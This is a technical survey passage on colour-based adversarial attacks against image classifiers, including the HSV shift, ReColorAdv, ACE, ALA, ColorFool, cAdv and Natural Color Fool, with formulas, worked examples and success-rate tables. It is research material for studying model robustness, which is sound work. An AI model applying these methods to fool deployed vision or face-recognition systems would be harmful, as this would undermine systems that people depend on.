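Hosseini and Poovendran also tried targeted attacks, which succeeded 35.4% of the time on pictures that VGG16 had classified correctly. Each picture had nine possible wrong labels, so the attacker could reach about three of them on average. For instance, VGG16 classified recoloured versions of one airplane as an automobile, a frog and a ship.

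Targeted attacks succeed much less often when there are many classes. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, ran the HSV shift as a targeted attack on ImageNet and succeeded only 1.2% of the time. They describe its search space as limited to two dimensions, which probably explains much of the low success rate. An attacker who can change only two numbers can cause an image to be mislabelled, but has little control over which of the 999 other labels it gets.

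### Average error and worst-case error

The 14% and the 5.7% describe the same network under the same kind of change, but the 14% is an average and the 5.7% approximates a worst case. The 14% estimates how often VGG16 errs after a random shift in a picture's hue, and it implies that the network would still be right about four times in five. The 5.7% counts a picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every shift the search tried.

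Repeated trials can turn a modest average error into a severe worst case. Suppose each trial independently fooled the network with probability 0.14. The share of pictures still correct after k trials would be 0.86 to the power k. After 20 trials, about 5% would be left, which is close to the published figure, so the remaining 980 trials would not be needed to reach it.

After 1,000 trials, however, VGG16 was still right on 5.7% of the pictures, whereas the same formula predicts that it would be right on none, since 0.86 to the power 1,000 is about 1 in 10⁶⁵. The trials cannot have been independent in this sense, mainly because pictures differ in how easily a change of hue makes VGG16 misclassify them. If 50 random hues have failed on a picture, probably few hues would work, so the 51st trial has a much lower chance of success than 14%.

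Suppose, as an artificial example, that half of all hues fool the network on 28% of the pictures and no hue fools it on the rest. The first trial then succeeds 14% of the time, but the network still classifies 72% of the pictures correctly after 20 trials, and also after 1,000. A first-trial success rate of 14% is thus compatible with almost any final accuracy from 0 to 86%, and the actual figure can be found only by running the search.

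Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) give some direct evidence in *ColorFool* that pictures differ in this way, though they used a different random colour search. They ran the search 500 times on each of thirteen ImageNet pictures. It needed few trials on the pictures where it always succeeded, and most runs on a given picture ended at the same wrong label. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that the outcome depends more on the picture than on chance.

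The saturation range in the HSV search also widens as the trials proceed. The saturation shift never exceeds 0.019 in the first 20 trials, so these trials change almost nothing but hue. Later trials include near-grey and very vivid versions of the image. These will fool the model in some cases where no hue shift alone can, which lowers the final accuracy.

The result therefore depends on the number of trials. To show the effect of a large number of trials, the table gives the chance that the search fools the network on a picture for which only new hues within one arc of the colour wheel work. This example ignores saturation.

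| Width of the arc | 1 trial | 20 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50° | 14% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5° | 1.4% | 24% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 1° | 0.3% | 5% | 24% | 94% |

With 20 trials, the search finds mostly weaknesses that span a wide range of hues. With 1,000, it will usually find a weakness only one degree wide, and the network then counts as fooled even if it is right at the other 359 degrees. This standard is reasonable for an attacker who can query the model freely, but average accuracy across hue shifts is a better guide for an attacker who gets a single attempt or a camera with a faulty colour setting.

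Because the saturation range is i/N, changing the budget N also changes every trial after the first. With N set to 100, the range reaches ±0.19 by the 20th trial, ten times as wide as with N set to 1,000. A longer search stopped after 100 trials therefore draws from narrower saturation ranges than a search designed for 100, so their success rates are not comparable.

### One attack, several names

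Later papers use different names for this attack. Shamsabadi and colleagues call it SemanticAdv, and Fazlija and colleagues shorten this to SemAdv. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) calls it SAE, for "semantic adversarial examples", and credits it as the first attack in this line of work.

The first of these names can cause confusion, because *SemanticAdv* (2019) is the title of an unrelated attack. That method edits attributes of a picture, such as the hair colour of a person in a portrait, by blending features inside an image-editing network, and does not shift hue or saturation across the picture. Its best-known result, a 67.7% success rate against a commercial-style face verification service without any queries to it, is therefore not evidence about the HSV shift.

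### Green skies and purple grass

The main objection to the attack is that its pictures look wrong. Laidlaw and Feizi complain of "green skies, purple fields of grass, and inverted street signs" (the signs refer to the earlier negatives). Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the problem to the method ignoring what a picture contains. A wall can be almost any colour, but people know what colour skin, sky and grass should be, and the attack applies the same shift to all of them.

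Hosseini and Poovendran call their images "smooth and natural-looking". The images are smooth, but the only safeguard for their naturalness is keeping the saturation shift small, and Hosseini and Poovendran did not ask people to judge the results. When Fazlija and colleagues later did so on ImageNet, raters tended to identify the images as modified.

Keeping the saturation shift small prevents washed-out and garish pictures, but it places no limit on hue. The attack draws δH from the whole circle, so half of all draws turn the hue by more than 90°, and only one in six stays within 30° of the original. In a landscape with a sky of RGB (110, 170, 230) and grass of (80, 140, 40), a δH of 0.75, or a quarter-turn backwards, changes the sky to light green (110, 230, 110) and the grass to brick red (140, 50, 40). The saturation shift in this example is 0, which is the best possible value of the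 measure that the attack minimises.

An attacker could limit hue in the same way as saturation, by starting with small shifts and widening the range. Hosseini and Poovendran did not report success by size of hue shift, so we can't tell from their results how much of the fall to 5.7% would remain if hue shifts were limited to, for example, 30°. Such a limit would presumably make many of the attacks fail, and the same shift would still apply to the whole image, so changing the colour of a car would also change the colour of the sky behind it.

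The objection concerns more than appearance, because the attack assumes that a person would still give the recoloured picture its original label. That assumption is fair for CIFAR-10 but weaker where classes differ partly in colour. Hosseini and colleagues had already warned that taking the negative of an image might change its correct label in datasets with many closely related classes, such as ImageNet, and a shift in hue might do the same. If recolouring gives a terrier the coat of another breed, a classifier that changes its answer may not be making a mistake.

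## Applying one smooth colour mapping to every pixel

A more flexible mapping than the HSV shift could move reds one way and blues another while still changing all pixels of the same colour in the same way. Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, uses such a mapping. Later attacks replaced its general mapping with the simpler curves found in photo-editing software.

### The functional threat model

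A threat model states which altered images an attacker may submit. In the functional threat model, the attacker chooses one function f and applies it to every pixel:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Equal colours stay equal, but different colours need not stay different. If f sends two different colours to the same new colour, any boundary between them disappears, and in the extreme case f paints the whole picture one colour. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore put two limits on f:

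|f(x) − x| ≤ ε for every colour x

‖(f(x) − x) − (f(x′) − x′)‖ ≤ ε_smooth for any two similar colours x and x′

The first constraint limits how far any colour may move. The second makes similar colours move in similar directions, so if the greens in a picture become lighter, the yellow-greens should too.

The HSV shift applies the same two shifts to every pixel, so it is a special case of the functional threat model, as is a photographic negative. But many HSV shifts would break both of the limits above. Raising saturation can turn two nearly identical greys pink and green, which is not smooth. A half-turn of hue changes the red channel of the burnt orange (200, 80, 40) by 160 steps out of 255. ReColorAdv allows about 25, and raising the orange's green value by that much turns its hue by only about 9°. ReColorAdv can treat each colour differently, but it has to fool the classifier with much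 smaller changes.

### ReColorAdv step by step

An attacker cannot search over all possible functions, so ReColorAdv stores f at a limited number of points and fills in the rest. Photo software uses the same device. As *Edit-aware RAW Reconstruction* (2025) explains, cameras and editing programs often apply a colour style through a 3D lookup table, which samples the colour change on a lattice. The attack works as follows:

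1. Lay a lattice of points through the colour space, and give each point a new colour. These new colours are the numbers that the attack adjusts.
2. Recolour each pixel by interpolating between the eight lattice points around its original colour.
3. Convert the result to RGB if necessary, give it to the classifier, and compute a loss.
4. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust the new colours at the lattice points.
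5. Clip any lattice point that has moved too far along one of the three axes.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and keep the image with the lowest loss.

Step 2 uses trilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the eight corners of a small cube. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that lattice points lie 60 steps apart. The orange (200, 80, 40) then sits between red values of 180 and 240, green values of 60 and 120, and blue values of 0 and 60. It is a third of the way along in red and green and two thirds of the way in blue. Each corner's weight is the product of three fractions, one per axis. For the corner (180, 60, 60) this gives 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27. Suppose also that the attack has raised the green value by 18 at the four corners with less red, and by 9 at the four with more:

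| Corner (R, G, B) | Weight | Change in green |
|---|---|---|
| 180, 60, 0 | 4/27 | +18 |
| 180, 60, 60 | 8/27 | +18 |
| 180, 120, 0 | 2/27 | +18 |
| 180, 120, 60 | 4/27 | +18 |
| 240, 60, 0 | 2/27 | +9 |
| 240, 60, 60 | 4/27 | +9 |
| 240, 120, 0 | 1/27 | +9 |
| 240, 120, 60 | 2/27 | +9 |

The first four weights add up to 18/27 and the others to 9/27, so the orange's green value rises by 12 + 3 = 15. Every pixel of (200, 80, 40) becomes (200, 95, 40). A slightly redder pixel, (210, 80, 40), lies halfway between the two red values and gains 13.5 in green, so the two shades stay close together. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, no pixel moves further than the corner that moved most. Clipping the lattice points in step 5 is therefore enough to limit every pixel.

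The real lattices are much finer. In RGB, Laidlaw and Feizi used 25 points along each axis, which makes 15,625 points and 46,875 numbers to adjust. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 1,024 pixels. The points lie about 10.6 steps apart, so two pixels that differ by more than about 21 steps in any channel have no corner in common, and interpolation does not tie their changes together. What ties them is a smoothness penalty, which adds up the differences between the shifts of neighbouring lattice points:

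L_smooth = Σⱼ Σₖ ‖(f(gⱼ) − gⱼ) − (f(gₖ) − gₖ)‖₂

Here gⱼ runs over the lattice points and gₖ over the neighbours of gⱼ. The penalty is zero if every lattice point moves by the same amount, but moving one point alone adds to the penalty for each of its neighbours.

The attack minimises L_adv + 0.05 × L_smooth, where L_adv compares the classifier's logits:

L_adv = max(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i, 0)

Z_y is the score of the correct class y. With scores of 2 for frog, 1 for cat and 0.1 for ship, a picture of a frog has a loss of 1, and the loss reaches 0 when another class catches up. (The published formula has the two scores the other way round, which would make the loss 0 for every correctly classified image.)

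Laidlaw and Feizi did the minimisation by projected gradient descent with Adam, a common method for choosing step sizes. They ran 300 steps in their main tests.

The bound in step 5 is 0.1 per channel in RGB, or about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale. In CIELUV it is 0.06 per axis, after rescaling L, u and v to run from 0 to 1. Laidlaw and Feizi describe this as 6 units of L and 3 units each of u and v, with smaller limits on u and v because people notice changes in colour more than in lightness. But their rescaling divides u and v by 200, so 0.06 would be 12 units. If so, the attack can change colour more than lightness, the opposite of what they intended.

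They also gave the CIELUV lattice fewer points in L (16) than in u and v (32 each). With more points in L, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

### Combining a colour mapping with small pixel changes

Laidlaw and Feizi proved that combining functional and additive changes lets an attacker produce images that neither kind of change can produce alone.

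The theorem concerns a grey image with at least two pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. The additive attacker may change each pixel by up to ε₁. The functional attacker may multiply all pixels by one number c between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ is greater than ε₁. The theorem holds if at least one pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

A two-pixel example shows why. Let ε₁ be 0.03 and ε₂ be 0.1, and let the left pixel be 0.5 and the right pixel 0.8. Darkening both by 10% gives 0.45 and 0.72, and then adding 0.03 to the left pixel gives 0.48 and 0.72. The additive attacker cannot produce this image because the right pixel has changed by 0.08, which is more than ε₁. The functional attacker cannot produce it either, because the right pixel requires c to be 0.9, which would make the left pixel 0.45.

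The proof relies on this functional attack being simple. A more flexible curve could map 0.5 to 0.48 and 0.8 to 0.72 directly. With a mapping as flexible as ReColorAdv's, adding small pixel changes helps mostly because it allows pixels of the same or similar colours to be changed differently. The theorem also doesn't show whether the extra images fool a classifier.

In the experiments, an additive attack alone, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.0%, so combining attacks could not reduce it further. Combining attacks did further reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

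### Results in four colour spaces

Laidlaw and Feizi tested ReColorAdv on a ResNet-32, a small network that classified 92.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The attack reduced its accuracy to 5.9% in RGB and 3.0% in CIELUV. If the originally misclassified pictures stayed misclassified, the attack's success rates were about 94% and 97%. The HSV shift had a success rate of about 94% against VGG16, but it often turned the whole picture an implausible colour.

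They also compared more versions of the attack in a shorter test with 100 steps:

| Version of ReColorAdv | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 92.3% |
| RGB | 8.2% |
| RGB, a separate curve for each channel | 9.3% |
| RGB, tighter bound on green and looser on blue | 8.4% |
| CIELUV | 4.4% |
| CIELUV, a separate curve for each axis | 8.4% |
| YPbPr | 2.6% |
| Modified HSV | 2.1% |

The modified HSV places colours in a hexagonal pyramid, which avoids the worst jumps in the gradient of ordinary HSV.

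In the table, the attack is strongest in HSV and weakest in RGB, but accuracy alone cannot show which space is best for an attacker, because an attack in any space becomes stronger when it may make larger changes. A fair ranking would need changes that are equally visible, and Laidlaw and Feizi did not ask people to rate the images. They describe HSV and YPbPr as inaccurate representations of how people see colour.

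Equal bounds would not have made the comparison fair either, because the same bound allows different changes in different spaces. A bound of 0.1 in RGB lets blue change by about 25 steps. In YPbPr, blue equals luma plus Pb/0.564, so moving both coordinates by 0.1 changes blue by about 0.28, or 71 steps. Laidlaw and Feizi report bounds for RGB and CIELUV, which they say permit similar total change, but not for YPbPr or HSV. The gap between RGB and CIELUV is therefore better evidence than the lead of YPbPr and HSV.

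Even that gap may be partly due to the number of steps. With the paper's learning rate of 0.001, Adam typically moves a number by about 0.001 per step. A lattice point can therefore reach the CIELUV bound of 0.06 in about 60 steps, but needs all 100 to reach the RGB bound of 0.1. Going from 100 to 300 steps lowered accuracy from 8.2% to 5.9% in RGB and from 4.4% to 3.0% in CIELUV, so the attack was still stronger in CIELUV, but by a smaller margin.

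In RGB, replacing the three-dimensional lattice with one curve each for red, green and blue raised accuracy under attack by only 1.1 points, so an attacker can give up most of the mapping's flexibility and weaken the attack only slightly.

### Colour curves from photo editing

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, made this simpler kind of mapping into an attack, known as ACE. They borrowed a filter that imitates the colour curves in programs such as Photoshop. The filter divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and draws a straight line across each. For a channel value x in piece k, the new value is

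F(x) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − (k − 1)) θₖ

Each θ is the amount the curve rises across one piece. The θs are never negative and add up to 1, so the curve goes from 0 to 1 and never falls. If every θ equals 1/K, the picture does not change.

With K = 4 and θs of 0.15, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, the curve darkens dark values and lightens bright ones. The orange's green value of 80 is 0.314 on the scale from 0 to 1, which puts it in the second piece. Its new value is 0.15 + (1.255 − 1) × 0.35 = 0.239, or 61. If red and blue follow the same curve, the orange becomes (211, 61, 24), which is redder and more vivid. Using one curve for all three channels leaves greys grey, but separate curves can tint them, which rotating the hue in HSV cannot do.

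ACE minimises the logit loss plus a penalty for moving away from the unchanged curve:

loss + λ Σᵢ (θᵢ − 1/K)²

Zhao and colleagues set K to 64 and λ to 5 and allowed up to 500 steps of Adam. They optimised the attack against Inception-V3 on 1,000 pictures with ImageNet labels, then tested the altered pictures on four other networks. The transfer rates count only pictures on which Inception-V3 and the other network agreed before the attack.

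| Attack | Inception-V3 | AlexNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | L2 of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's additive attack | 99.6% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.0 |
| ReColorAdv, bound 16/255 | 79.3% | 9.8% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 18.9 |
| ReColorAdv, bound 51/255 | 89.2% | 31.2% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 10.8% | 47.5 |
| ACE | 93.2% | 41.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 12.4% | 40.6 |

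ACE transferred better than the additive attack to every network, but it also changed the pictures far more. The two ReColorAdv rows show that loosening the bound on the size of the change multiplied the transfer rate by roughly three or more. ACE had only a small advantage over the looser version, except on AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the networks.

A longer version of the work, *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), replaced the penalty with a direct bound on the θs and renamed the attack AdvCF. With the bound set to 16, one piece of the curve can be up to 16 times as steep as another. This time they tuned the attacks to transfer about equally well before comparing them on other measures. AdvCF fooled Inception-V3 on 88.7% of pictures, and ReColorAdv fooled it on 90.0%. Asked which of two attacked pictures they would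 rather share online, raters chose ReColorAdv's 67.1% of the time. These results did not support the original claim that the filter gives a better trade-off between strength and image quality, although the filter is still simpler and anyone can reproduce its result by hand in photo software.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the attack depends on the gradient by replacing gradient descent with random draws of the θs, much like the random search behind the HSV shift. Even with ten times as many trials, the random version was much weaker under the same bound. Increasing K weakened it further, because there were more values to choose at random.

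The other experiment used two popular Instagram styles. Applying the styles alone lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% for one and 87.8% for the other. When the attack optimised its curves to fool the classifier while staying close to the same styles, accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%.

### Changing lightness and leaving colour alone

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced the adversarial lightness attack (ALA), which applies the same kind of curve to a single coordinate. The attack converts the picture to Lab, passes L through a curve with 64 pieces, leaves a and b unchanged, and converts back. Huang and colleagues reasoned that people often see the same scene in different light, so a change in lightness should arouse less suspicion than an unnatural colour, such as a purple river. ReColorAdv had already fooled networks that take only greyscale pictures as input, which suggested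 that changing lightness alone might be enough to fool a network.

The first version of ALA used a curve that always rises, and it was weaker than rival attacks. Huang and colleagues then let the curve fall as well as rise, and started the search from random slopes instead of the unchanged picture. These changes made the attack much stronger but produced overexposed and patchy images. To fix this, they kept L between the lowest and highest values in the original picture and penalised flat stretches of the curve, which merge different shades into one. They measured the visible change with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images. A lower score means the images are more similar.

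| Version of ALA | Success rate on ResNet50 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Rising curve | 84.3% | 0.072 |
| Curve may also fall | 94.2% | 0.080 |
| Curve may fall, random start | 99.0% | 0.195 |
| The same with both limits on lightness | 97.5% | 0.124 |

Where the curve falls, pixels that were darker become the lighter ones. Over that part of the range, the picture becomes a photographic negative, but only in lightness. Huang and colleagues argue that people accept odd patterns of light and shade because real lighting is complicated. But a real lamp brightens some places more than others, whereas a single curve changes all pixels of the same lightness in the same way, whether they are on the object or in the background.

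ALA also changes colour slightly, because some of its edits fall outside the sRGB gamut. Raising the burnt orange from a lightness of 49.7 to 75 with the same a and b would need 1.24 times the red light a screen can produce. Clipping lowers the lightness to about 72 and shifts the hue.

In the same test on 3,000 ImageNet pictures, ACE fooled ResNet50 on 96.8%, almost as many as ALA. Its LPIPS was 0.297. ACE's pictures transferred better to other networks, fooling DenseNet121 41.0% of the time, VGG19 61.7% and MobileNet-v2 58.0%, against 28.6%, 44.1% and 43.4% for ALA. An attacker who needs transfer therefore has reason to prefer ACE's colour curves, though one who has the target network's weights may prefer ALA's lightness changes. The evidence that ALA's pictures look more natural comes from LPIPS and two other automatic measures, not from human raters.

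Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on real objects. They photographed each object, computed an adversarial version of the photograph with a simpler 16-piece curve, arranged lamps to reproduce its colours, and photographed the object again. ResNet50 misclassified the new photographs for 40 of the 50 objects. The lamps could only approximate the computed image, so the errors cannot depend on matching its pixel values exactly.

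A coloured film in front of a camera offers a more direct way to change all the colours in a scene. *Adversarial Color Film* (2022) simulated 27 films on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The most effective was magenta, which lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 36.6 points to 49.3%. Because the same film covered every picture, this is an average error under one fixed change, and an attacker who could choose a film for each picture would do better. (This attack is also abbreviated AdvCF, but it has no connection with the colour curves of Zhao and colleagues.)

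The four main attacks differ greatly in how many numbers they search over:

| Attack | What it changes | Numbers to search | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSV shift | Hue and saturation, by fixed amounts | 2 | Random |
| ReColorAdv | All three coordinates together | 46,875 in RGB, 49,152 in CIELUV | Gradient |
| ACE | Red, green and blue, by curves | 64 per channel | Gradient |
| ALA | Lightness, by one curve | 64 | Gradient |

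### Filter attacks since 2025

Several recent attacks are also described as filters or lighting changes, but they can turn pixels of the same colour into different colours. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) uses a model that reconstructs illumination to change a scene's lighting, and tests the results on vision-language models. Two pixels of the same colour can change differently if the new light falls on only one of them. This is closer to real lighting than ALA's curve, but it requires a model of the scene's light instead of 64 numbers.

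*Almost for Free* (2026) uses "filter" in another sense, to mean a convolution, which it optimises. A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, so an orange pixel in the middle of an orange wall can come out differently from one at the wall's edge. Like a colour curve, a convolution has few numbers to optimise, but it can blur or sharpen outlines that a colour mapping would leave in place.

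*AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to imitate Instagram styles while preventing face recognition. Once trained, each network applies its filter to a new photograph in one pass, without computing gradients for it. Participants in a 630-person study found these filters significantly more acceptable than earlier tools for hiding a face from recognition software. The aim resembles that of the Instagram-style colour curves, but these networks can alter two pixels of the same colour differently.

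The colour curves still work on newer models. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AdvCF on CLIP, a widely used model that classifies a picture by matching it to written descriptions. With 64 pieces per curve and only 50 steps, the attack cut CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%.

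## Recolouring chosen regions of an image

Attacks that recolour a whole picture at once can produce green skies and purple grass. An attacker can avoid this by dividing the picture into regions and choosing colours according to what each region shows. ColorFool sets the permitted colours by hand, cAdv uses a network that colours black-and-white photographs, and Natural Color Fool uses a library of real photographs.

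### ColorFool's colour rules

ColorFool, an attack by Shamsabadi and colleagues, first uses a segmentation network to label every pixel by the kind of thing it belongs to. It treats people, vegetation, water and sky as sensitive, because viewers would notice odd colours there. Everything else, such as carpets and cars, is non-sensitive.

The attack converts the picture to Lab, keeps L, and adds the same amounts to a and b throughout a region:

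(L, a, b) → (L, a + α Nₐ, b + α N_b), where α = n/N

Here n is the number of the current trial and N is the maximum number of trials. Each trial draws new values of Nₐ and N_b at random, and the search stops as soon as the classifier's label changes. Because α grows from nearly 0 to 1, small changes come first. The permitted draws depend on the lowest and highest values of a and b already in the region:

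| Region | Range of Nₐ | Range of N_b | Colours after a full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Vegetation | −128 − a_min to −a_max | −b_min to 127 − b_max | Between green and yellow |
| Water and sky | −128 − a_min to −a_max | −128 − b_min to −b_max | Between green and blue |
| Everything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 | Any |

Each sensitive region gets its own randomly drawn colour shift, but all the non-sensitive regions share one, so a car and the road under it still change colour together.

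The sky colour that the HSV shift turned light green, RGB (110, 170, 230), is (67.9, −2.8, −36.1) in Lab. If a runs from −6 to 0 and b from −40 to −20 across the whole sky, Nₐ can be anything from −122 to 0 and N_b anything from −88 to 20. The table shows the effect of α for one fixed draw, Nₐ = −40 and N_b = 10.

| α | Lab | RGB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.9, −2.8, −36.1 | 110, 170, 230 |
| 0.1 | 67.9, −6.8, −35.1 | 99, 172, 228 |
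| 0.5 | 67.9, −22.8, −31.1 | 23, 179, 221 |
| 1 | 67.9, −42.8, −26.1 | Outside the gamut, clipped to 0, 187, 211 |

The sky barely changes at a tenth of full strength, but at half strength it turns a vivid turquoise, which the rules still allow. The rules exclude the brick-red grass of the HSV shift, but they permit a quarter of the a–b plane for sky, including greens that few real skies have.

They also fit some natural colours badly. A deep blue sky of RGB (60, 110, 190) has an a value of about +10, because strong blues lie towards red on Lab's a axis. Every permitted Nₐ is then negative, so the attack can only shift this sky towards green. The same is true of red autumn leaves and orange sunsets.

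### Why the HSV shift transfers better

Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet pictures, three from each class, and gave the altered pictures to two other networks. Their success rate was the share of all the pictures whose label changed. AlexNet, one of the two other networks, classified only 51.7% of the unaltered pictures correctly, so its labels were probably easy to change.

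| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSV shift | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |
| ColorFool without rules for sensitive regions | 94.8% | 36.2% | 60.8% |
| Fine noise designed to transfer | 99.2% | 23.5% | 17.6% |

ColorFool did slightly better than the HSV shift on the network it attacked and much worse on other networks. Shamsabadi and colleagues explain that the HSV shift greatly changes the colours of the whole picture. It changes the regions that matter most to a classifier, which helps the attack work on other networks, but also the regions where people are most sensitive to colour, which makes the picture look unnatural.

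The third row suggests that the size of the change matters more than its location. Without its rules, ColorFool also recolours people, sky and grass, yet its transfer to AlexNet rises by only 1.6 points, still 16 points behind the HSV shift. The remaining gap probably comes from the order of the search. The HSV shift draws from the full range of hues on its first trial, whereas ColorFool starts with tiny changes and stops at the first one that works. Its images therefore often barely fool ResNet-50, and another network may still classify them correctly. The HSV shift also alters lightness, which ColorFool changes only through clipping.

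Results in the opposite direction fit this explanation. ColorFool changed AlexNet's label on 99.5% of pictures, but only 11.4% of those pictures also changed ResNet-50's. A small colour change is enough to fool a weak network, so the search ends early. The HSV shift reached 35.9% in the same test.

### cAdv and the colourisation network

Bhattad and colleagues replaced hand-written rules with a network that had learned to colour black-and-white photographs. It receives the L channel and predicts a and b for every pixel. A user can guide it by supplying hints, which are the correct colours at a few points, and a mask that marks where the hints are. Their attack, cAdv, treats the hints and the mask as the things to adjust:

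minimise J( F( C(X_L, X_ab, M) ), t ) over X_ab and M

C is the colourisation network, X_L is the original lightness, X_ab holds the hints, and M is the mask. F is the classifier, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and J is a loss that falls as the classifier gives t a higher probability. Gradient descent backpropagates through both networks but leaves their weights fixed. The colourisation network has learned that colours are usually smooth within an object and change at its edges, so its output tends to follow this pattern even when the hints are adversarial.

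Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the colourisation network's weights. This made the optimisation easier, but the colours were no longer realistic, because nothing made the network keep what it had learned about natural pictures.

To decide which regions to leave alone, they used the network's own uncertainty. Before settling on a colour, it assigns each possible colour a probability, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how ambiguous the colour is:

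H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If the network gives a road pixel a 90% chance of being grey and a 10% chance of being brown, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives an umbrella pixel five colours at 20% each, the entropy is 1.61. The attack should therefore keep the road grey and recolour the umbrella. In outline:

1. Smooth the a and b channels of the original picture and group its pixels into eight clusters of similar colour.
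2. Average the entropy over each cluster.
3. Take 50 hints from the original colours of the k clusters with the lowest entropy.
4. Adjust the hints and the mask until the classifier gives the target label and its confidence has settled.

A larger k keeps more of the picture near its original colours. Bhattad and colleagues preferred k = 4. More hints also bring the colours closer to the original, but with 500 hints, the attack had to match so many colours while also fooling the classifier that the results often looked unrealistic.

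Unlike ColorFool, this method needs no list of sensitive objects, and it can protect a road or a tree trunk as readily as a face. But the clusters are based on colour rather than objects, so a grey car and a grey road can end up in the same cluster. The entropy also reflects what is common in the training photographs, and people may judge differently what looks odd.

With k = 4, cAdv changed the networks' correct label to the chosen wrong one for 99.8% of images on ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 and 100% on VGG19. The images came from ten ImageNet classes. The HSV shift, which adjusts only two numbers, had succeeded 1.2% of the time.

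cAdv was far less effective against other networks. Of the images made for ResNet-50, 28.6% fooled DenseNet121 and 31.0% fooled VGG19, compared with 16.5% and 11.0% for Carlini and Wagner's additive attack. Transfer fell as k rose, so cAdv has the same trade-off as ColorFool, in which colours closer to the original look more realistic but fool other networks less often.

### Colours from a library of photographs

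*Natural Color Fool* (NCF) criticises both earlier attacks for restricting colour changes too much in order to look natural, and proposes allowing large changes as long as the new colours occur in real pictures. It takes these colours from a library built from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled every region. For each of 150 kinds of region, the library holds 20 groups of similar colour distributions, and the attack picks one distribution from a group at random. A building might get the colours of brick in one draw and concrete in another.

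For each new picture, a segmentation network finds the regions, and the attack draws a colour distribution for each. It then merges these into one target distribution, weighted by the area of each region, and recolours the picture with a formula from film and photo editing:

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H, where T Σ Tᵀ = Σ_H

Here x is a pixel's Lab colour, μ is the picture's mean colour, and Σ is its covariance, a 3 × 3 matrix of how much L, a and b each vary and how much they vary together. μ_H and Σ_H are the same quantities for the target. T is a 3 × 3 matrix that gives the recoloured picture the target's covariance while changing colours as little as possible.

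NCF chooses colours for each region but applies the same transformation to the whole image, since T and the two means are the same for every pixel. Considering only the b channel, suppose a picture is half sky, with a b of −36, and half grass, with a b of 45. The mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 40.5. If the library supplies a hazy sky at −10 and dry grass at 30, the target has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. The formula becomes b′ = (20/40.5)(b − 4.5) + 10, which gives the sky −10 and the grass 30, as intended.

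Suppose the library supplies a sunset sky at 50 and grass at 20. The target mean is 35 and the standard deviation is 15, so the formula gives the sky 20 and the grass 50, each the colour meant for the other. The full formula also uses L and a, which prevents some of these swaps, but the method matches the colours of the whole picture rather than those of each region. In this respect NCF is closer to a whole-image colour mapping than to ColorFool. NCF can also change lightness, which ColorFool and cAdv try to keep.

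The attacker chooses among possible recolourings with a substitute model, a network whose weights are available:

1. Draw 50 target distributions and keep the one that most favours a wrong label on the substitute.
2. Improve T with 15 gradient steps, moving no entry by more than 0.2.
3. Repeat both steps ten times and keep the best result.

The next table shows results for 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures made with ResNet-18 as the substitute. ViT-S and DeiT-S are vision transformers, a newer design that splits a picture into patches and compares them with one another. Each figure is a share of all 1,000 pictures, including those the model already got wrong, so the first row is the baseline.

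| Pictures | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11.4% | 7.5% | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| HSV shift | 46.9% | 37.0% | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 39.9% | 38.1% | 21.4% | 17.3% |
| ColorFool | 27.8% | 22.9% | 35.5% | 9.2% |
| cAdv | 40.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| NCF | 72.1% | 66.7% | 53.0% | 32.8% |

NCF had the highest success rate on all four networks. Assuming the images that ResNet-50 originally misclassified stayed misclassified, NCF fooled it on about 64% of the rest. On DeiT-S, the same calculation gives 29% for NCF and less than 4% for ColorFool. ColorFool's 59.2% transfer to AlexNet was therefore a poor predictor of its transfer to stronger networks. The HSV shift again transferred better than ColorFool to every network in the table.

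Realistic colours explain only part of NCF's lead. In a separate test with Inception-v3 as the substitute, the full attack made ResNet-50 misclassify 47.7% of pictures. This fell to 39.1% without the gradient steps and to 33.0% without the gradient steps or the repeats, below the 36.5% for the HSV shift. The library still matters, because the full search reached only about 14% without it.

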